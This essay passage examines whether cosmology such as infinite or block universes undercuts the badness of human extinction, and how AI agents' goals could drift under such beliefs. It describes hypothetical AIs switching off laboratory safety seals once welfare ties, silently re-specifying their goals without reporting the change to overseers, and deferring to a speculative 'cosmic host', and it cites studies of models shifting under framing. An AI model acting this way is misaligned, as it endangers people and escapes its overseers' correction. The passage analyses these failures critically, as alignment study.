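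Parfit's remark to Oates was about someone who had lived, and it doesn't apply to the people who appear only in the longer history. If the pathogen kills everyone, those people have no place in the block at all, whereas Raymond Smith is real at another time. Whether their absence is a loss depends on whether one sides with McMahan or Roberts about people who never exist, and eternalism doesn't help to decide between them. It implies that future people are real if there are going to be any, but the pathogen determines whether there will be any.

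The victims' own losses also remain. The life of a child who dies in the pandemic at five occupies five years of the block when it might have occupied eighty. Feldman's account of Diana's death applies unchanged to the child, and we can extend it to humanity by asking whether human history as a whole would have been better if the pathogen hadn't ended it. Knutzen's unfinished tasks also stay unfinished, since a project abandoned halfway has no completed stage anywhere in the block.

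Parfit rightly saw no conflict between his consolation and the importance of preventing extinction. Even Timeless has a reason to regret dying young, because his life as a whole then contains less well-being. He lacks only the growing dread that most people feel as death approaches. A species with his attitude would be no more troubled by its extinction a month beforehand than a century beforehand, but at both times it would still prefer a longer history.

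Eternalism answers Anders's claim that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had ever lived. On an eternalist view, nothing that happens later can remove Cleopatra from reality. The comfort is limited, because most presentists also accept that it will always be true that she lived. Eternalism also doesn't preserve any memory of her. Someone who minds that nobody will ever again read Sappho or hear Bach is worried about the later parts of the block, which contain no readers or listeners after the pathogen.

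In a block universe, suffering is permanent too. If the good years of the victims' lives remain part of reality, so do the months in which they were dying, along with every famine and massacre in history. This should trouble people who find the block universe comforting, but it gives no special support to pro-extinctionists, because ending humanity would prevent further human suffering without removing any that has already occurred.

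The timing of this consolation also matters. Einstein and Parfit were writing about deaths that nobody could prevent any longer, when the only question left was how to bear them. Extinction would leave no one to console, so anyone who offers this consolation has to offer it beforehand, while prevention may still be possible. A doctor who accepts eternalism doesn't treat the belief that lives are eternally real as a reason to withhold treatment from a patient, and it is no better a reason to withhold a vaccine from eight billion people.

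### Eternalism and fatalism

Another argument for indifference also starts from the block universe. If the future is as real as the past, the block either contains our extinction in the coming year or it doesn't. A vaccine seems useless if it does and unnecessary if it doesn't. Rietdijk reached a similar conclusion. He argued that because a distant observer can truly say that some event in our future is happening now, we can do nothing to prevent it and have no free will.

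*The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument* traces the mistake to two meanings of "determined". An event is physically determined if earlier conditions and the laws of nature make it inevitable. It is determinate if there is a definite fact about whether it happens. On standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present fixes whether tomorrow's measurement of an electron's spin will give "up" or "down". If eternalism is true, there is still a fact about which result occurs tomorrow.

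Even physical determinism wouldn't make the vaccine useless. Smallpox disappeared because people vaccinated against it. Its disappearance is now a fixed fact, and nobody concludes that it would have happened without the vaccinations. If humanity survives the pathogen in the block universe, it may survive because researchers developed a vaccine. The argument that a vaccine is unnecessary if humanity survives ignores this possibility. The argument that a vaccine is useless if humanity dies out similarly ignores that people may die out because they failed to develop one.

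The future can depend on what people choose, even though no one can make something happen that isn't going to happen, which would be a contradiction on any theory of time. If the researchers had stayed at home, human history would have been shorter and the block would have been different. Eternalism allows this because it is only the claim that all of actual history is real, not that no other history was possible. Under modal realism, by contrast, the collection of worlds could not have been different.

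Some philosophers hold that free will requires an open future, in which more than one outcome is really possible. They may think the block universe rules out such freedom, though *The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument* suggests that even this is uncertain. Others think that acting freely means doing what one wants, which a definite future doesn't prevent. The answer affects whether the researchers deserve praise, but the vaccine protects people either way.

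Mira, the distant astronaut, doesn't change this. By her reckoning, the last death is happening now only if it happens on Earth a year from today. She can't see it, and its light will take about 2.5 million years to travel that far. If researchers here develop a vaccine in time, then by her reckoning it is now an ordinary day on Earth, with eight billion people alive.

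## What an AI with such beliefs would do

People who come to believe in an infinite universe usually still take ordinary precautions, such as looking both ways before they cross the road. An artificial agent's behavior may be less stable, because its designers may have defined its goal in terms of a model of the world that it later abandons. The formal study of this problem began with de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

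### How a goal can come loose from the world

De Blanc considers an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is about atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined objects, it no longer has a rule for telling good states of the world from bad ones. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world consists of.

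Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc objects that the signal is only a stand-in for the changes the designers want, and that the agent might tamper with it. He proposes translating the old goal into the new model instead.

1. Each model has a finite list of possible states. The agent's actions move the world from one state to another, and each state gives probabilities for what the agent's sensors register.
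2. A map φ matches every state of the new model with one or more states of the old model, using probabilities. A second map goes the other way.
3. A search program looks for the pair of maps that lets each model imitate the other best. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict what an action does there and translate the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The sensor readings should agree too.
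4. A new state s then gets its value from the old states o₁, o₂ and so on that match it, where U is the old goal's score:

value of s = φ(o₁|s) × U(o₁) + φ(o₂|s) × U(o₂) + …

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four places. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new corridor's middle place about equally between the old corridor's two middle places. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind and takes too much computation for large ones.

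A simplified version of our case shows how the method would treat extinction. Suppose the agent's goal is that humans exist, and its old model has two states, one in which humans are alive on Earth and one in which they are dead. The new model adds human civilisations elsewhere that the agent can neither see nor affect. These are alive in both states, so the new model also has only two. In each model, releasing the pathogen moves the world from the first state to the second, and the sensors register people only in the first. Because the two models have the same structure, the best map matches "Earth dead, others alive" with the old state "dead", and the agent still counts extinction as a failure.

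Translating by the meaning of the words gives the opposite result, because "humans exist" is true in both states of the new model. De Blanc's method protects us here because it ignores that meaning, but ignoring it would be a fault if the designers had meant humans anywhere.

The shift caused by learning cosmology is also harder to notice than the one caused by learning quantum theory. The agent that learns quantum theory can't apply its goal until it finds a translation. An agent that learns cosmology can still apply words like "human" and "welfare", but because they now cover far more than they used to, it can reach different answers without any sign of trouble. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* warns that some such changes might go undetected until they do harm.

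Later writers also call the problem ontology identification, and no general solution has won acceptance. One objection is that de Blanc's agent is unlike the systems people build. If designers specify a goal and a model together, the agent may keep the model and describe everything it learns in the old terms. A system that learns its goals from examples has no such specification, so the problem broadens to how it applies what it has learned to any unfamiliar situation. The original problem remains, because all the examples come from Earth and can't show whether "human welfare" means welfare on Earth or everywhere.

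### Five goals under seven pictures

The table shows how an agent would judge the pathogen under five goals if it applied each goal literally. The table assumes that the lost lives would have been good, that the agent considers only what its acts cause, and that no humans live elsewhere in the vast finite universe. The many-worlds column weights branches in the usual way. Both that column and the block universe column assume a finite number of people.

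| Goal | Vast finite universe | Infinite flat space | Eternal inflation | Many worlds | Modal realism | Mathematical universe | Block universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare in all that exists | worse | no verdict | no verdict | worse | no difference | needs weights | worse |
| Maximise average welfare | depends | no difference | needs a measure | depends | no difference | needs weights | depends |
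| Ensure that humans exist somewhere | worse | no difference | no difference | no difference | no difference | no difference | depends |
| Protect the humans living here | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Do what its overseers would endorse | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse |

The agent in the top row will work hard on a vaccine if it believes the universe is finite. If it later concludes from cosmology that space is infinite, the same goal no longer gives it any reason to do so. Even a small credence in an infinite universe is enough to remove the reason, because the infinite case dominates the expected total.

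Wanting humans to exist somewhere is more robust in this respect. If the agent is 99% sure that there are humans on distant planets, extinction on Earth lowers the probability that its goal is met from 100% to 99%, so it still prefers to prevent the extinction. But it cares a hundredth as much as it did when it thought humans lived only on Earth. If it also wants to save money, and cares about that as much as before, it may no longer be willing to pay for a vaccine it would once have bought.

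The same goal is ambiguous about tense. In a block universe, if "exist" covers all times, the goal was permanently met when the first human was born, so extinction makes no difference to whether it is met. Designers who want humanity to continue have to specify humans at every future time. They also have to specify the place, because otherwise humans on distant planets could satisfy the goal.

The average view is the only one of the five on which new beliefs could turn extinction from a loss into an improvement. Suppose the agent first thinks that humans are the only people, that past lives averaged 3 and that future lives would average 4. Extinction would then lower the average. Later the agent discovers a vast population elsewhere with an average of 5, so each human life at 4 now counts as −1. Killing eight billion people loses 3 units per person, or 24 billion in total, but preventing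 the 800 trillion births that would have followed gains 800 trillion, more than 33,000 times as much. The agent would prefer that everyone became infertile and nobody died early, since that would avoid the loss of 24 billion.

The entries in the last two rows don't change with the agent's cosmology, but both goals have gaps. An agent that only protects the humans living here would not object to Glover's pill, which would leave everyone happy but infertile. An agent that does what its overseers would endorse depends on how its designers define endorsement. If endorsement only means that nobody complains, the agent could achieve it by leaving nobody alive. If it means what the overseers would endorse after learning everything the agent knows, the agent has to predict how they would react to the same arguments about infinite worlds, and it might wrongly predict that they would accept them. The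 entries in the bottom row assume that the overseers would object to extinction, as nearly everyone would.

### What an agent does when everything ties

A goal that ranks no act above any other gives no reason either to release the pathogen or to stop it. An agent with no other goal and no way of breaking ties would have no basis for choosing. A real system's behavior in that position depends on the rest of its design.

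For example, ordinary computer arithmetic has a symbol for infinity, and adding 48 billion to infinity gives infinity again. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which never counts as greater than anything. A simple program for choosing an act goes through a list of options and replaces its current choice only when it finds one with a higher score. If every score is infinite or not a number, the program keeps whichever option came first.

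Designers could choose a better rule. The table shows what several rules would lead to if the pathogen is still locked in a laboratory and if it is already spreading.

| Rule for breaking ties | Pathogen in the laboratory | Pathogen already spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | stays locked up | no vaccine |
| Take the cheapest option | stays locked up, unless keeping it there costs more | no vaccine |
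| Choose at random | may escape | a vaccine only by luck |
| Do what would be best in a finite world | stays locked up | vaccine |
| Ask the overseers | stays locked up | vaccine, if they answer in time |

Random choice is dangerous because small risks accumulate over many decisions. If a system picks at random from a thousand plans at each decision, and one of them would kill everyone, it has a 63% chance of picking that plan at least once in a thousand decisions.

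Doing nothing is the most familiar safeguard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes inaction a model's default when two of its most basic rules conflict. The same instruction would also suit a tie between acts, though that is a different problem from a conflict between rules. Inaction works well against dangers the system might cause, but badly against outside dangers it could prevent.

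A second goal can also break the tie. Imagine an AI that runs the laboratory and ranks plans by human welfare first, using the electricity bill only to choose between plans that are equally good for people. While it believes the universe is finite, it would never switch off the safety seals to save power. If a belief in an infinite universe leads it to treat all plans as equally good for people, it switches the seals off to lower the bill, even though nobody gave it a reason to harm anyone.

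If the designers had instead added welfare and electricity into a single score, infinite welfare would make differences in electricity irrelevant too. The AI would then have no preference about anything, including whether people switched it off. It would be useless for stopping a pandemic, but it would have no more reason to resist its operators than to obey them. A system is therefore more worrying when one of its goals no longer affects its choices but others still do.

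### Whether an AI would repair its own goal

A capable AI would probably notice that plans it had ranked far apart now had the same score, and it could read what Bostrom and others have written about infinitarian paralysis. But if its only goal is to maximize total value, it would have no reason to fix the problem, because repairing the goal would score the same as leaving it alone, just as developing a vaccine would score the same as doing nothing.

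The agent could try to settle the matter while it still has clear preferences, as a person who expects to lose their judgement can write down instructions while they are well. This is harder for a total maximiser, because any credence in an infinite universe already produces the tie between its options. Its motive to fix the problem would have to come from something else, such as a trained habit of treating absurd results as signs of a mistake.

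Suppose the AI does repair its goal. There are several ways to do so, and its past behaviour may not favor any of them. In a finite universe with a fixed number N of planets, the average value per planet is

density = total value / N.

Dividing every score by the same N doesn't change which option comes first, so an AI that maximised the total and one that maximised density would have made the same choices throughout training. An AI that added up the differences between outcomes would have made those choices too. Once these AIs believe in infinitely many planets, only the third still counts the death of Earth as a loss. Their designers could not have worked out which of these goals they had built from good behaviour under the old model.

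Other repairs give the right answer about extinction but the wrong answer to other questions. For example, an AI could make its total finite by halving the weight of a person's welfare for every 1,000 kilometres between them and its main computer. It would count the death of everyone on Earth as a serious loss. But someone 10,000 kilometres away would matter about a thousandth as much as someone beside the computer, so the AI would strongly favour people nearby when distributing a scarce vaccine.

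Philosophers choose between these rules largely by checking them against cases, as Bostrom does when he rejects the plain sum. An AI without this kind of judgement might prefer whichever rule was simplest or easiest to compute. An AI that learned from human writing would know how people react to the cases, which gives some grounds for hope. But it could know that people find a result monstrous and still not reject it for that reason. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, so that agents meant to serve human values could do the same.

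An AI would tend to approve of whatever repair it chose, because it would judge the repair by its new goal. An AI that had settled on measuring value by its density would find nothing wrong with ignoring one planet, so it would have no motive to report the change. An AI that aims at what its overseers endorse has an advantage, because it can ask people how to resolve the problem and wait for an answer.

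### Deferring to a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that a very large cosmos may give an AI additional duties. By "cosmic host" he means the beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because there are so many ways it could.

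The host may care what happens in our region even if it cannot physically reach it. It may also influence us indirectly. If we care about places the host controls, and what it does there depends on what it predicts we will do, we have a reason to take its wishes into account. Bostrom suggests that powerful beings might settle on common norms over time, as countries have done with the Geneva Convention.

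Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting these norms. Breaking them might have bad consequences for us. Good manners may also require us to respect them. If everyone else in a shared sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger has some reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths, we have no obvious reason to expect our species to know them better than beings who surpass us in every other field of knowledge. He concludes that we should build superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen", and that caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth may be objectionable.

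None of this makes human extinction acceptable, but it doesn't clearly rule it out either. Bostrom thinks the host may well want us to build superintelligence, so it probably wouldn't want a pathogen to wipe us out before we did. Its view of a superintelligence that replaced us is less clear. Bostrom notes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similarly modest wants would make a better neighbour than one that always wanted more resources, so the host has a reason to hope we succeed in giving AI our values. But if the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such AIs usually end up with the same goal, he thinks it may prefer that we fail.

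Bostrom presents all this as a draft and says it doesn't cover every relevant consideration. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes the argument as a ladder on which each rung depends on those below. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense, some must be able to coordinate over vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must then give us reasons to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what they are. Someone who gave each of these five rungs an 80% chance, assuming the ones below it held, would give the whole argument only a 33% chance, or 3% if they gave each rung 50%.

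Several steps in the argument are open to doubt. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, lie dormant for billions of years or simply not care what happens elsewhere. If one were strong enough to impose its will with almost no effort, the result would be domination rather than a norm, and our reasons to comply would be mainly prudential. Civilisations that never meet could coordinate only by predicting each other, which becomes unreliable when they think in very different ways.

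Even if the host exists, an AI has to guess what the host wants, which makes it a poor guide, especially on extinction. The AI doesn't need the host to conclude that killing eight billion people is wrong, and if it guesses that the host permits the killing, people have good reason to distrust the guess. We have much better grounds for believing that it would be wrong to kill everyone than for believing anything about the opinions of distant superintelligences, even though Bostrom is right that we are fallible and human moral opinion has often been badly wrong.

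### Tests of language models

Today's language models don't maximise an explicit sum, so we can't predict their behaviour from the table of goals. The obvious experiment is to have a model make the same decision about extinction with and without the premise that the universe is infinite. As of October 2026, there was no known published test of this kind, or any that gave models an argument for cosmic indifference and then observed their behaviour. A few studies are similar enough to be informative.

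*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tests Bostrom's idea on language models from late 2025 and early 2026. It uses 30 scenarios that other language models wrote from science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each, the models chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the norms of a cosmic host. They answered once without special instructions and once with a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that expressed 90% confidence in the host.

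Without the constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer in 18% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7%. The constitution raised these rates by 17 and 3 percentage points, respectively. Gemini's rate rose more, by 25 points, when the constitution contained only abstract reasoning about how similar agents should choose, with no mention of aliens or simulations. Most models ranked the cosmic answer last. In one scenario, the constitution made several models less likely to choose the cosmic answer, because it also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering.

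Long conversations had similar results. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the host, and the one instructed to be more sympathetic had mostly given in to the critic after about 24 turns. Gemini pointed out that an AI that defers to unseen authorities could obey anyone who claims to speak for them, and called this the "False God Exploit".

These results suggest that some models will give a cosmic perspective more weight if a prompt tells them to, but a model can defer to a cosmic host without being indifferent to extinction. The results are also fragile, since most figures come from three runs of the 30 scenarios. Gemini's 17-point rise amounts to about 15 answers out of 90, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by only 12 points.

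Other studies test attitudes that an argument for indifference might start from. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that language models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, but strongly reject harming some people to benefit others. A model with these attitudes might accept the argument's impartial premise and still refuse to release the pathogen, but whether it would see an urgent need for a vaccine is less clear.

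How someone presents an argument may also matter. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with four leading models about 200 moral dilemmas. In each conversation, the user gave a reason for an act and a reason against it.

- Swapping the order of the two reasons changed the model's judgement in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model.
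- Spreading the reasons over several messages instead of one changed it in 10–24% of cases.
- When the user stated a view of their own, judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average.
- Irrelevant remarks, for example about the weather, made no real difference.

The models also adjusted their justifications to fit the user's opinion. The results show that a model's answer to a single question is weak evidence of what it would conclude after a long argument about infinity. They don't show that a patient user could talk a model into accepting extinction, because the dilemmas had no obvious right answer, whereas most people think the answer about extinction is obvious.

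A model's estimate of the probability of extinction doesn't show whether the model thinks extinction would be a catastrophe or wouldn't matter. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%.

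### What developers tell their models

Parts of the published guidance apply to any clever argument for doing something terrible, though none of it discusses infinite universes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules rank highest, and no developer or user can override them. Most of them prohibit contributing to catastrophes, injuring people or breaking the law. OpenAI tells models not to let anything of lower authority, including moral appeals and their own earlier messages, affect how they interpret these rules. So a model that had argued in its earlier messages that a local extinction doesn't matter would have no more authority to reinterpret a root-level rule than a user who made the same argument.

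OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of settling moral questions on a very broad scale. This choice also limits the damage a mistaken theory of value could do, since the model's obedience doesn't depend on having the right one. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

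Anthropic relies more on its models' judgement. Its main guidance is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, has also written on infinite ethics. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company prefers giving reasons to giving rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The exceptions are a few rules it calls hard constraints, which name especially dangerous kinds of behaviour that Claude must never engage in.

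A hard constraint avoids the problem of infinite value because it doesn't require comparing totals. A rule against helping to kill everyone applies equally whether the universe contains one inhabited planet or infinitely many. But such a rule doesn't oblige an AI to stop a pathogen that somebody else has released. The AI also needs some concern for the people at risk to do that.

Anthropic asks Claude to consider how severe a harm is, whether it can be reversed and how many people it affects. On an ordinary reading, the death of everyone on Earth scores about as badly as possible on all three, whatever share of the universe's population the victims make up. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how much difference its own action makes. An AI that accepted Knutzen's argument might wrongly reason that its help makes no difference because every possible history happens anyway. Anthropic's example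 of help that makes little difference is providing information that is already freely available, where refusing would protect nobody. Developing the vaccine is different because it would save eight billion people who would otherwise die.
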